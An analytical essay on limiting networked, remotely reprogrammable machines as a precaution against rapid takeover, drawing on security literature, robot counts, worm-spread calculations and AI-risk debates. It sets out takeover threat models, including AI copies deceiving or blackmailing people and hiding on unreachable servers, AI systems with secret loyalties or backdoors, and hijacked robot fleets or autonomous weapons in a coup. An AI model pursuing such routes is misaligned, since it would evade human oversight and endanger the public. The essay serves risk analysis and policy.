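# Limiting the spread of networked, reprogrammable technology as a precaution against rapid takeover

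## What would it mean to limit the spread of networked, reprogrammable machines?

Cars, robots, drones, household appliances and factory controllers increasingly run on software that their makers can rewrite remotely. A maker can fix a fault in a million machines overnight. But anyone who takes over the maker's update system, whether a criminal, a government, a faction inside the company or an AI system, controls all of those machines at once. Since at least 2017, some computer security specialists, joined more recently by researchers on AI risk, have argued that societies should limit such machines by having fewer of them, making them less capable, connecting fewer of them or restricting who supplies them. The worst case, a sudden seizure of power using captured machines, has never happened, so the proposal is a precaution.

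### The terms, with a car as the example

In an older car, the accelerator pedal pulls a cable to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. To change how the throttle responds, a mechanic has to open the bonnet of that particular car. In a newer car, the pedal sends a signal to a computer, which sets the throttle. The maker may also be able to send this car new software by radio.

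The newer car is *networked*, meaning that it can receive data or commands from outside through a communications link. It is also *software-defined*, meaning that software sets its functions and someone can change that software after the sale. A car can have either property alone. If it has a computer-controlled throttle but no radio, it is software-defined, but only a person who plugs a cable into it in a workshop can alter the software. A car with a radio that receives traffic reports is networked, but no message to the radio can move the throttle if a mechanical cable controls it. An attacker can take over the throttle remotely only if the car has both properties and a path inside it connects the radio to the throttle's computer. Such paths are common. *Click Here to Kill Everyone* (2017), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes a modern car as a system of over 100 computers,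 about 20 of them in the engine, all networked together.

The *update channel* is the route by which a maker or operator sends new software to machines in use. Schneier compares two cases. In 2015, Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million cars to fix a software vulnerability. In September 2016, Tesla sent a security patch to all of its Model S cars overnight by remote connection. Schneier grants that Tesla's method looks plainly better, but he asks what new vulnerabilities it creates. Someone could use the same channel to sabotage every car.

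The damage sabotage can do depends on the *installed base*, the number of machines of a given kind in use at one time, and on whether those machines fail separately or together. A *common-mode failure* is the failure of many machines at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Suppose a town has 1,000 cars, each with a 1 per cent chance of a stuck throttle on a given day. With cable throttles, the faults are independent. About ten cars fail each day, rarely fewer than three or more than twenty, and the chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If every car instead runs the same throttle software, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that a bad update ruins it, the average is still ten failures a day. But on about 99 days in 100 no cars fail, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. An attacker who can trigger the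 flaw can choose when that day comes.

*Rapid takeover* means that an AI system or a small group seizes decisive control over a society faster than institutions can respond. The police can deal with one hijacked car, but they could not respond in time if someone stopped every car of a popular model in the same minute. Even that attack would not yet give the attacker control over the society.

### Four things a policy can limit

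A limit on **numbers** caps how many of these machines are in use. For example, a government might allow throttles that can be reprogrammed by radio in only a fifth of new cars, though each of those cars would be just as easy to take over as before.

A limit on **capability** restricts what the machine can do, no matter who controls it. A mechanical stop that keeps the throttle from opening past a certain point would do this, because software cannot override it.

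A limit on **connection** changes who can access the cars' systems without reducing the number of cars or their speed. It might allow throttle software to be changed only through a cable in a workshop, or require the car's radio and throttle to have separate wiring. Repairs would be slower, as Chrysler's recall suggests.

A limit on **suppliers** restricts who makes the car or its radio, or who controls the update channel. A government can bar a firm it distrusts, or it can cap any one firm's share so that no single channel reaches most of the cars. These two measures can conflict, because barring a firm may push its customers to the largest remaining maker, and one stolen key would then give access to more cars than before.

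A rough formula shows how the four limits combine. Let N be the number of machines in use, r the share of them that one intrusion can reach, and h the harm that one captured machine can do. The harm from a single intrusion is then about N × r × h. A cap on numbers lowers N, a limit on capability lowers h, and limits on connection lower r. Limits on suppliers also lower r if they split up the market. Halving any one of the three factors halves the estimated harm, so a country that wants many machines can in principle offset some of the added risk by dividing them so that one intrusion reaches a smaller share. The formula is crude because harm does not rise in proportion to the number of machines captured. For example, a few dozen stalled cars can block a motorway, and the next thousand add little.

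These are all limits on machines rather than on AI. Rules on AI models govern who may train or release a system and with what safeguards, and rules on computing power govern the chips and data centres that training needs. Both kinds of rule restrict only one possible attacker, an advanced AI. Limits on machines reduce what any attacker could capture, so they work just as well against a hostile state or a disgruntled engineer with no advanced AI. They do nothing about harm that an AI system could do without taking over machines, such as by fraud or persuasion. A rule that kept advanced AI out of a car's steering computer would count as a limit on the car, because the same model could still run elsewhere.

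### Where the idea comes from

In *A Rubicon* (2018), an essay for the Hoover Institution, the computer-security specialist Daniel Geer makes the fullest argument that a technology's spread can itself be a danger. He starts from the premise, which he treats as nearly self-evident, that risk comes from dependence, so a society's total risk rises with its total dependence.

Geer adds that dependence is transitive. If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C, even if A has never heard of C. Someone who owns no connected car still depends on connected vehicles if the lorries that stock the local shop are connected. Risk passes along these chains, though in his account benefit does not, so people who have declined a technology are still exposed to its failures.

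Geer next argues that software mechanisms almost always share a common way of failing, while manual mechanisms almost never do. Software's complexity also hides how systems depend on one another, so nobody can estimate how much a society depends on software as a whole. He expects people to underestimate that dependence and therefore to secure it only for the short run. He also describes a loop in which engineers fix the known faults, accidents become rarer, everyone comes to believe the problem is solved, and people depend on the system still more, so that the danger is largest after a long calm.

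From this he concludes that a technology that is adopted widely enough becomes "hazardous merely and entirely because of the level of its adoption". The hazard is not apparent early on, when the technology has few users and other methods are still around. His historical parallel is the potato in Ireland, which doubled the population in sixty years. By the onset of the famine, most of the Irish lived on potatoes and milk alone.

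On this view, identical spare machines protect against random breakdown, since two identical pumps seldom wear out on the same day, but they make matters worse against an intelligent opponent, because they all share the same weakness. A backup that does the same job by a different mechanism is more useful. Geer distrusts the rival strategy of outspending attackers on defensive software, because the defending algorithms would have to modify themselves and people would come to depend on those as well. He prefers to keep an "analog option" alive and in regular use, by law where necessary. His one worked example is cash, which Massachusetts requires merchants to accept. He concedes that manual methods are often inefficient but thinks keeping them is cheap, because the old equipment is already paid for, whereas a society that let it decay could not afford to build it again.

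Geer's argument is mostly deduction, and the evidence he cites is mixed. Sandy Clark and colleagues found that the more familiar a body of code is, the sooner people discover its vulnerabilities, which makes widely reused software riskier. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that stable code under stable oversight has fewer vulnerabilities over time. Wide adoption of a program that changes slowly might therefore be safer than Geer's conclusion suggests, and his own complaint is partly about the speed of change. "Merely and entirely" is also too strong on his own premises. Fifty million cable throttles are no more likely to fail together than fifty are. Adoption becomes hazardous when the machines share a flaw or a controller, so a policy could limit shared flaws and shared control as well as adoption.

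Geer worries mainly about losing services that people need. He comes closer to the subject of takeover only near the end, where he writes that freedom may depend on not giving algorithms a monopoly on the use of force. A year earlier, Schneier had started with machines that hardly anyone depended on. In October 2016 an attacker took over large numbers of webcams, home routers and digital video recorders and used them to flood Dyn, a company that provided an essential service to many large websites. Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went down. The devices' owners noticed nothing and had no reason to care, and the sellers had moved on to newer models. The harm fell on people who had neither bought nor sold the devices, which economists call an externality. Looking only at dependence would miss this hazard, because a device that nobody depends on can still be used in an attack.

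Schneier adds that the internet now has sensors, computers that interpret what the sensors gather, and actuators, the parts that move, heat or unlock things. He calls this system a "world-size robot" that no one set out to build. He argues that attack is easier than defence on the internet because the defender has to secure every point of a complex system, while the attacker needs only one weak point. Attacks also spread by copying. By his account, whoever discovered the vulnerability behind the Dyn attack released the code publicly, and within a week a dozen attack tools were using it.

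Most of what he asks for is ordinary regulation, with a new agency, security standards and liability for firms that ignore them. As a fallback, he says people should not connect a complex system if they cannot secure it as well as its physical capabilities require. He suggests devices that communicate only locally, devices deliberately "fettered" so that they are no longer general-purpose computers, and systems that do not interoperate. These measures limit connection and capability, but he proposes no cap on the number of devices. He also leaves unresolved a conflict between systems that do not interoperate and his earlier request that devices from different makers do so, in order to weaken monopolies. Both requests are reasonable, but a regulator could not always grant both.

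In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) extend the concern to robots and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. Their proposals cover robots' capabilities, connections and suppliers, and include weaker grip strength and updates only by wire. They are much more cautious than Geer about restricting machines in general. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they find few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost.

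### How many such machines there are

Schneier guessed in 2017 that connectivity would soon peak and that people would then start choosing what to leave unconnected. That has not happened yet. *State of IoT 2025* (2025), from the market-research firm IoT Analytics, put the number of connected devices worldwide at 21.1 billion for the end of 2025. That was 14 per cent more than a year earlier, according to IoT Business News's copy of the report (2025), and the firm expects 39 billion in 2030. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026), from the consultancy Analysys Mason, gives a much lower count of internet of things (IoT) connections. The usual source for robots is the industry's own body, the International Federation of Robotics, which published its 2025 figures in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*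 (2026) and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

| Kind of machine | Figure for 2025 | In use, or sold that year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices of all kinds | 21.1 billion | In use | IoT Analytics |
| IoT connections, probably wide-area only | More than 4 billion | In use | Saunders |
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In use | International Federation of Robotics |
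| Consumer robots, mostly domestic | Almost 34.2 million | Sold | International Federation of Robotics |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Sold | International Federation of Robotics |
| Full-size humanoid robots | About 7,000 | Sold | International Federation of Robotics |

The fivefold gap between the top two rows comes mostly from different definitions. *IoT forecast* (Saunders, Kasujee and Taylor, 2025), an earlier edition of the Analysys Mason figures, covered only wide-area connections, which run over long-distance networks such as mobile networks. IoT Analytics also includes short-range links. IoT Business News reports that Wi-Fi makes up 32 per cent of the IoT Analytics total, Bluetooth 24 per cent and cellular 22 per cent. IoT Analytics counted 4.1 billion cellular connections in 2024, which is close to the *IoT forecast* figure. *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as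 AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026) attributes 45 per cent of the 21.1 billion devices to businesses, which leaves about 11.6 billion for everyone else. "Enterprise" is broader than "industrial" here and includes electronic supermarket shelf labels, which could show wrong prices if captured, as well as factory controllers.

The robot figures have the opposite gap, because they count machines that are reprogrammable but not necessarily networked. The International Federation of Robotics bases its count of five million industrial robots on a definition from the International Organization for Standardization that does not require a network connection, so it is unknown how many of them anyone could reach from outside the factory. The total is also an estimate, though the federation collects data from nearly all suppliers. The service-robot numbers are weaker because they come from a sample of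 238 suppliers, are not projected to the whole industry, and give a year's sales, which do not show how many robots are in use. For humanoids, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), adds that the tally excludes consumer and military models, and that research institutions, or companies gathering data to train AI, bought many of the machines.

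Chinese makers installed 195,000 industrial robots in China in 2025, about a third of all installations worldwide that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics. IoT Business News reports that five network operators managed 83 per cent of the world's cellular device connections in 2024, with China Mobile alone managing 44 per cent. These operators can disconnect a device, though they may not be able to rewrite its software.

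None of these tallies lists cars separately. IoT Analytics groups them with other cellular devices. Vermeer and colleagues include autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots in their projection of the world's robots, which leaves out ordinary human-driven cars whose throttles receive software by radio. The number that would matter most for a limit is how many machines are networked, software-defined and strong enough to hurt someone. It lies somewhere between the five million robots and the 21 billion devices, but none of these sources estimates it.

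## Would more connected machines make a rapid takeover easier?

An AI system runs on computers in data centres, so it needs people or other machines to arrest a minister, guard a transmitter, repair a power line or bring fuel to a generator. At present people do nearly all of this work, and they can refuse, just as soldiers can refuse to join a general's coup. The case for thinking that connected machines make a rapid takeover easier starts from this dependence on people, because each machine that can do one of these jobs removes someone whose refusal might have stopped the attempt.

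### Work that people can refuse to do

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could gradually erode people's influence, describes two checks on governments. A government relies on its police, intelligence services and army to stay in power. If it does too much harm to the population these forces come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Ordinary people can also protest and, as a last resort, revolt. The paper argues that AI could weaken both checks, because autonomous units would do the work of soldiers, and automated surveillance might let a state predict unrest and shut it down early. The paper is about slow change, but a fast seizure of power also depends on these people, who must obey at short notice.

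Vermeer and colleagues, who warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under an adversary's control, apply the idea to civilian machines. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as an employee who turns on the organisation, because the robot is already in the house, refinery or warehouse when the attacker takes control. Their table sorts the dangers by attacker and severity. An individual could use captured robots to stalk and extort, or at worst to cause a mass-casualty event. An organised group could run a terror campaign or cause several such events. A hostile state could threaten leaders and their families, and could go as far as insurgency or general warfare.

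The severe end of the table includes a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles would carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other driverless vehicles blocked the motorways and driverless locomotives blocked the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container-shipping capacity. Repairs might also be slow, because robots could by then have replaced many trained repair workers.

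This would be a catastrophe, but it would not give the attacker control of California's government by the next day. Vermeer and colleagues give no probability for the scenario, and their worst cases assume that the attacker has AGI and that many robots share a flaw. The scenario is relevant to takeover mainly because one of the aims they list is to impede the movement of military forces. An attacker who already had some means of ruling, such as a faction of the army, could use captured vehicles to keep loyal troops away from the capital.

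### Seizing a fleet or building one

An attacker who needs robots can build them or take over existing ones. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 robots and needs 10 million. Building that many means doubling the fleet about ten times, which takes about ten years at one doubling a year. If 10 million suitable robots are already at work in homes and warehouses, the attacker needs only as long as it takes to break in and replace their software. A cap on the number of robots in use leaves fewer to take over, so the attacker has to rely on those that factories add each year.

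The ten-year figure depends on the doubling time, for which the evidence is poor. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a conversation in the magazine Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra asks whether one should extrapolate if robot production went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in successive years, but these numbers are hypothetical. At the 2025 growth rate of 14 per cent, the number of connected devices of all kinds would double in a little over five years, but most of those devices have no limbs or wheels.

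Lee expects robots to spread slowly, taking 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He once visited Starship, a company whose small delivery robots drive along pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger but its robots were still not everywhere, even though, as far as he could tell, the hardware had needed no major breakthrough. He expects driverless taxis to follow the same course, with Waymo still needing years to build up its fleet even though the technology now works.

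At the other extreme, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to create a robot economy within months, according to Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with him. Car factories use components similar to those in robots and could switch to making robots, much as civilian factories switched to military goods in wartime. AI systems would steer today's robots through the welding and assembly, or coach unskilled workers to do it. A robot fleet would have to double about every five weeks to grow a thousandfold in a year.

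Capturing an existing fleet of robots would save an attacker some months if Kokotajlo is right, or a decade or two if Lee is right. A captured fleet is therefore most useful when robots are slow to build, but slow building also means that for many years there are few robots to capture.

Captured robots would also wear out. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. If robots broke down at random, after a week on average, and nobody repaired them, about 450 out of 10 million would still be working after ten weeks. If they lasted a year on average, more than 8 million would. Flimsy robots could be used in a short attack, but an AI system that relied on them for longer would need people to repair them.

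### Takeover without robots

The main counterargument is that AI systems could win without any robots at the start. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in a blog post, and Lee later replied to it. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. If training a system with human-level skills takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and each running copy uses 10^14 operations a second, then the computation used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

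Copies of an AI could earn money online, rent more computers, and pay people to act for them, or deceive or blackmail them into it. People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would first need a site that their opponents couldn't reach, which human allies could buy in their own names. From there, the copies could develop weapons, including biological ones, and later build robots.

In a reply in the readers' comments at Understanding AI, Lee rejects the idea that AIs could make enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. He argues that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would guess what they were making, and some would tell the government. Building on a deserted island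 would first require a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee admits that a system smarter than he is might think of something he cannot, but he expects that any attacker other than a state would be "noticed and stopped" long before it became a global threat.

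Lee offers the difficulty of secret rearmament as a reason to doubt takeover stories, but it also makes the machines already in use matter more. A factory that has made delivery robots for years already has its permits, and its workers have nothing to report. An attacker who couldn't rearm in secret could instead capture machines that customers bought for ordinary reasons, though Lee also doubts that those machines would be strong enough. One reader suggested that a hostile AI could misdirect drivers through a mapping service and have toy robots and drones shipped from a warehouse whose staff pack whatever appears on their computer. Lee answered that he had trouble seeing how traffic jams and consumer drones would add up to taking over the world. The reader replied that an AI might get much of what it wanted by making it harder for certain people to vote or reach meetings.

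His objection has less force against routes that need no arms industry. Bribery and persuasion require no factory, and a small laboratory for making a pathogen is easier to hide than a tank factory. But an AI system that killed the people who maintain its power supply and computers would eventually shut down, unless machines could take over their work.

### How long AI will depend on human labour

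Cotra calls AI *self-sufficient* when AI systems, together with the mines, factories and robots they operate, could maintain themselves and keep growing in number even if every human died. She thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct, and that they will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

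Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly software. If so, better AI could make existing robots more useful without changing their bodies, and a fleet that looks harmless when people buy it could become dangerous later. Lee puts more weight on hardware. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge. Limiting robots' physical abilities is a more useful precaution if Cotra is right, because the limit would still hold after a software update.

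They also disagree about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on such knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

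For a takeover, how many people AI systems need matters more than when they stop needing anyone. Cotra guesses that the current population of AI systems depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of people who were coerced or willing to defect could do all the work. She finds it plausible that millions of robots with only thousands of human helpers could sustain a sizeable AI population. Lee disagrees, because the jobs that need a person are scattered across the world. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs for a long time while people do the rest.

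But an AI system could take control long before it had enough robots to be self-sufficient. Lee thinks it possible in theory that an AI could run a whole society through people who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. An AI system that already had firm control could also make people build the robots it lacked, while the chips and solar panels already installed kept working for some years. This is the strongest case for the claim that the machines would be built after a takeover anyway. The claim is weaker while control is still in dispute, because workers can then strike, sabotage equipment or side with the resistance. If a large fleet of capable robots already existed at that point, workers would have much less bargaining power.

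Cotra also describes a path to takeover that does not require robots. A superintelligent system could direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Limiting cars and humanoids would not block that path, though it might slow the laboratory work if robots were going to do it.

In the comments, Lee recommends preventing AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. Some of his newsletter's readers go further. One suggests banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly so that computers still need people to maintain them. Another would keep repair robots off the internet and let an on-site operator run up to ten of them. The first reader objects that inspectors can detect dexterity more easily than a hidden wireless link, which matters if some countries or firms will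 try to cheat. A third thinks any such restriction gives up too much productivity, and would rather work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### How much risk the machines add

Even if AI could take over without robots, having them might make its success more likely. Few people seem to have written about this. The forum post *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) asked for readings on the question, having found "scarcely anything". Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, two prominent writers on AI risk, had argued that AI could take over without general-purpose robots, but according to the post they had not addressed how much risk existing robots would add. The post suggested that robots might help an AI by giving it hands and by making data centres easier to secure, though a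 superintelligence might have so many other ways to win that the robots would hardly matter.

How much connected machines help an attacker depends on how likely the takeover is to succeed without them. Let p be the probability that an attempted takeover succeeds by other routes, and let q be the probability that an installed base of connected machines turns a failure into a success. The machines then add (1 − p)q to the probability of success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 0.2. If p is 0.9, the machines add only 0.02, because the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway. If p is 0.1, they add 0.18, nearly tripling the probability of success to 0.28.

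With q fixed, the precaution seems to do the most good against the weakest attackers. But a weak attacker is also less likely to be able to break into a fleet and direct it, so the last column of this table sets q at 0.4 times p, which makes it rise with the attacker's ability. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Chance of success by other routes (p) | Risk added if q is always 0.2 | Risk added if q is 0.4 × p |
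|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.036 |

On the more realistic assumption, connected machines add the most risk when AI systems are good enough to seize a great many of them, but not good enough to be confident of winning through money, persuasion or biology alone. The precaution is aimed at these systems, and would achieve little against a superintelligence of the kind Kokotajlo describes. If AI systems pass quickly from weak to overwhelming, the precaution might help only briefly, perhaps for less time than it takes to pass a law and replace a fleet of cars. It would help for longer if progress is slower, or if systems of middling ability remain in use for many years.

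The calculation also assumes that someone attempts a takeover. An attacker with poor odds may wait, and a large fleet that is easy to capture could prompt an attempt. Nobody has measured any of the quantities involved, so the following numbers are only an example. If p is 0.1, q is 0.2 and the chance of an attempt in a given decade is 5 per cent, the machines raise the chance of a successful takeover in that decade from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. If they also double the chance of an attempt, it rises to 2.8 per cent. Machines that stay under their owners' control could help the defence by carrying supplies or guarding buildings, which would lower the chance of a successful takeover.

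### Small groups with automated forces

Captured machines help most when a takeover attempt has middling odds, as attempts by human conspirators often do. The conspirators may have money, contacts and a plan but still fail because too few soldiers join them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI systems internally, argues that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. In its hypothetical case, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the firm's next system and begin using it to gather power for themselves.

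The fullest treatment is *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Its starting point is that even dictators rely on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this spreads power through a society. AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could remove the need for those people. The report identifies three risk factors: AI systems that are loyal to a single person, AI systems with secret loyalties that nobody else detects, and exclusive access by a few people to the most capable systems. Exclusive access makes the other two worse, since a head of state could ask an AI how to install loyal systems in the army, and a chief executive could use one to hide loyalties in products that others buy. Davidson, Finnveden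 and Hadshar are most concerned about armed forces, where drones and robots could fully replace human soldiers.

Some of these plots don't require owning the machines. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post prompted by the hacking ability of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, recounts a scenario from the same report. Once fully autonomous weapons are in wide use, someone with strong enough hacking ability could compromise many of them at once, disabling some and commanding others. During a constitutional crisis, that might be enough to bring down democratic institutions. The post adds that coups have historically succeeded with good timing and very few military resources, so the plotters need not capture a large number of machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what rapid AI progress could bring, lists several ways to take over an automated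 army, including political subversion, hidden back doors and instructions that insiders plant. The culprits could be foreign enemies, employees of the firms that build the systems, or politicians already in office. The paper also says that a group outside any state might build an automated force from scratch, a step Lee thinks the authorities would notice.

No coup of this kind has happened, but these scenarios require less than those in which AI systems rule alone. The plotters are human, they can inherit a working state with its tax offices and power stations, and most of the population can go on working as before. The plotters need machines only for the few jobs where a refusal would make the plan fail, such as holding the parliament building or firing on a crowd.

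This narrows down which machines a limit would have to cover. A few thousand armed robots could be decisive in holding a parliament, while a million connected refrigerators would be of little use. The same point affects which of the four kinds of limit would help. Dividing the robots among separate networks, or barring a distrusted supplier, makes things harder for a hacker or a disloyal engineer. Neither hinders a president who is entitled to command the robots and gives the order through the proper channel. A cap on the number of armed robots would hinder even that president, who would still have to ask human soldiers to do the rest.

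## How quickly could connected machines be seized, and how many would be enough?

Seizing connected machines helps an attacker only if it happens faster than defenders can respond and captures enough machines to have a decisive effect. The best evidence on speed comes from *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. No real cases show how many machines would be enough, so researchers have simulated what would happen if an attacker stopped thousands of cars, or switched on millions of air conditioners, at the same moment.

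### How fast a worm spreads

The SQL Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. They estimated that it infected at least 75,000 computers, perhaps considerably more.

Slammer found its victims by guessing. An internet address was then a 32-bit number, which allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Early on, each infected computer sent the worm to about 4,000 random addresses a second. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, about one guess in 57,000 found one. The early growth rate was therefore

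scans per second × vulnerable machines ÷ 2^32 = 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07

new infections a second for each infected computer, or one about every 14 seconds. Each new victim starts guessing too, so the total grows exponentially. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which comes to about 10 seconds.

The same team's preliminary analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for the first minute, but its agreement with the formula is partly luck. The 8.5 seconds comes from an estimate that each infected computer infected about seven others a minute, a rate that would double the total in about 6 seconds if every new victim started infecting others at once. The formula would give seven a minute if about 125,000 machines were vulnerable, which is possible because 75,000 is only a minimum.

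A worm's exponential growth soon ends because more and more of its guesses land on computers it has already infected. Slammer also ran out of network capacity, as infected computers competed with one another for bandwidth. It peaked after about three minutes at 55 million scans a second. Fewer than 14,000 of the infected computers could have produced that many scans at their early pace.

The table below applies the formula to smaller populations. It assumes one infected computer at the start and unlimited network capacity, so the spread in the first row is faster than the real worm's.

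| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time at the start | Time to infect 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 20,000 | 37 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 2.7 hours |

Halving the number of machines gives defenders about three extra minutes. The number of vulnerable machines worldwide would have to fall to about 200 for the doubling time to reach an hour. Moore and colleagues similarly observed that attackers once had little reason to target programs that ran on 20,000 machines or fewer, because random guesses so rarely found a machine running them. They noted that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect all of those machines in under an hour.

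How fast a worm spreads can depend far more on how quickly it guesses addresses than on how many targets there are. Code Red, an earlier worm, infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, nearly five times Slammer's known total, but its infections took about 37 minutes to double. The formula implies that each copy tried only about four addresses a second. Unlike Slammer, Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address before it could go on.

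Human defenders barely reduced the number of infections. Microsoft had already released a fix, but tens of thousands of computers still lacked it. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which relieved their networks, but by then nearly every vulnerable computer was infected. Slammer carried no instructions to do harm, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and disrupted the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Three members of the team, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, had warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of internet computers.

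### Slower and quieter captures

The worm formula covers only machines that a stranger can reach by guessing an address. Many household devices sit behind a router that drops unrequested incoming messages. Newer internet addresses are 128 bits long, and a worm guessing them at Slammer's speed would probably not find even one of 75,000 machines in the lifetime of the universe. Limiting connection can therefore stop a worm of this kind, while capping the number of machines hardly slows it.

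Neither obstacle slows an attacker who controls the update channel. The maker's servers can already reach each machine, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how to find it. Tesla's overnight patch would have taken about as long if the company had sold half as many cars. A cap on numbers would leave the attacker with fewer cars but would not delay the takeover.

An attacker can also gather machines slowly. Mirai, the software behind the 2016 attack on Dyn, captured about 600,000 devices within a few months, according to *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018). It spread thousands of times more slowly than Slammer, but that was fast enough because the owners of the webcams and routers noticed nothing. Moore and colleagues estimated that if Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and many of the captured computers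 might never have been found, leaving the attacker free to use them at any later time.

For a takeover, then, the speed of capture may matter less than whether anyone detects it. A conspirator could spend a year taking control of delivery robots, then order them all to act in the same second, leaving the authorities no time to respond. The hacking ability of AI systems, which prompted the forum post on Mythos and coups, probably matters most when the attacker is looking for a flaw that many machines share. After that, the network's capacity determines how quickly the machines can be seized.

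Some of the machines that could do physical damage have known flaws. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Sthapit and colleagues, 2021) mentions one in a brand of air conditioner that could let an outsider switch the unit on or off or change its settings. It also reports that researchers have found vulnerabilities in electric car chargers and in solar inverters, which convert a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. A flaw in one product does not show that anyone could capture a million machines, and the devices Mirai captured were mostly small electronics with no motor or heater. Studies of how much damage a large fleet could do therefore assume that the machines have already been captured.

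### Stopped cars in Manhattan

The simplest way to misuse a seized car is to stop it in the road. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, point out that many kinds of attack could have this result. Even a safety feature could cause it, since a car that detects an intrusion may enter a safe mode and stop.

Vivek and colleagues simulated individual drivers on a three-lane road and disabled some of the cars at random. When stopped cars happened to lie across every lane, close enough together that nothing could get past them, traffic dropped to zero at once, however few other cars were on the road. In an ordinary jam, traffic slows gradually as cars pile up behind an obstruction.

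Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road, because a third car has no room to weave between them. For a road of length L with k lanes and n stopped cars in each lane, all in random positions, the probability of a complete blockage is

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L) × (2 − s/L))^(k − 1)]^(n^k)

where s is 14 metres.

On a two-lane road one kilometre long, the chance that a given stopped car in the left lane is within 14 metres of a given stopped car in the right lane is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 0.028. With six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 such pairs. The chance that none of the pairs blocks the road is 0.972 to the power of 36, or 0.36, so the chance of a blockage is 0.64. With three cars in each lane, there are nine pairs, and the chance of a blockage falls to 0.22.

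Halving the number of stopped cars cuts the number of pairs to a quarter. A modest reduction in the number of vulnerable cars can therefore prevent a lot of damage, although it would do little to slow a worm. Wider roads are also harder to block. Six stopped cars in each lane of a three-lane road have only about a 15% chance of causing a blockage, while one stopped car is enough to block a single-lane road.

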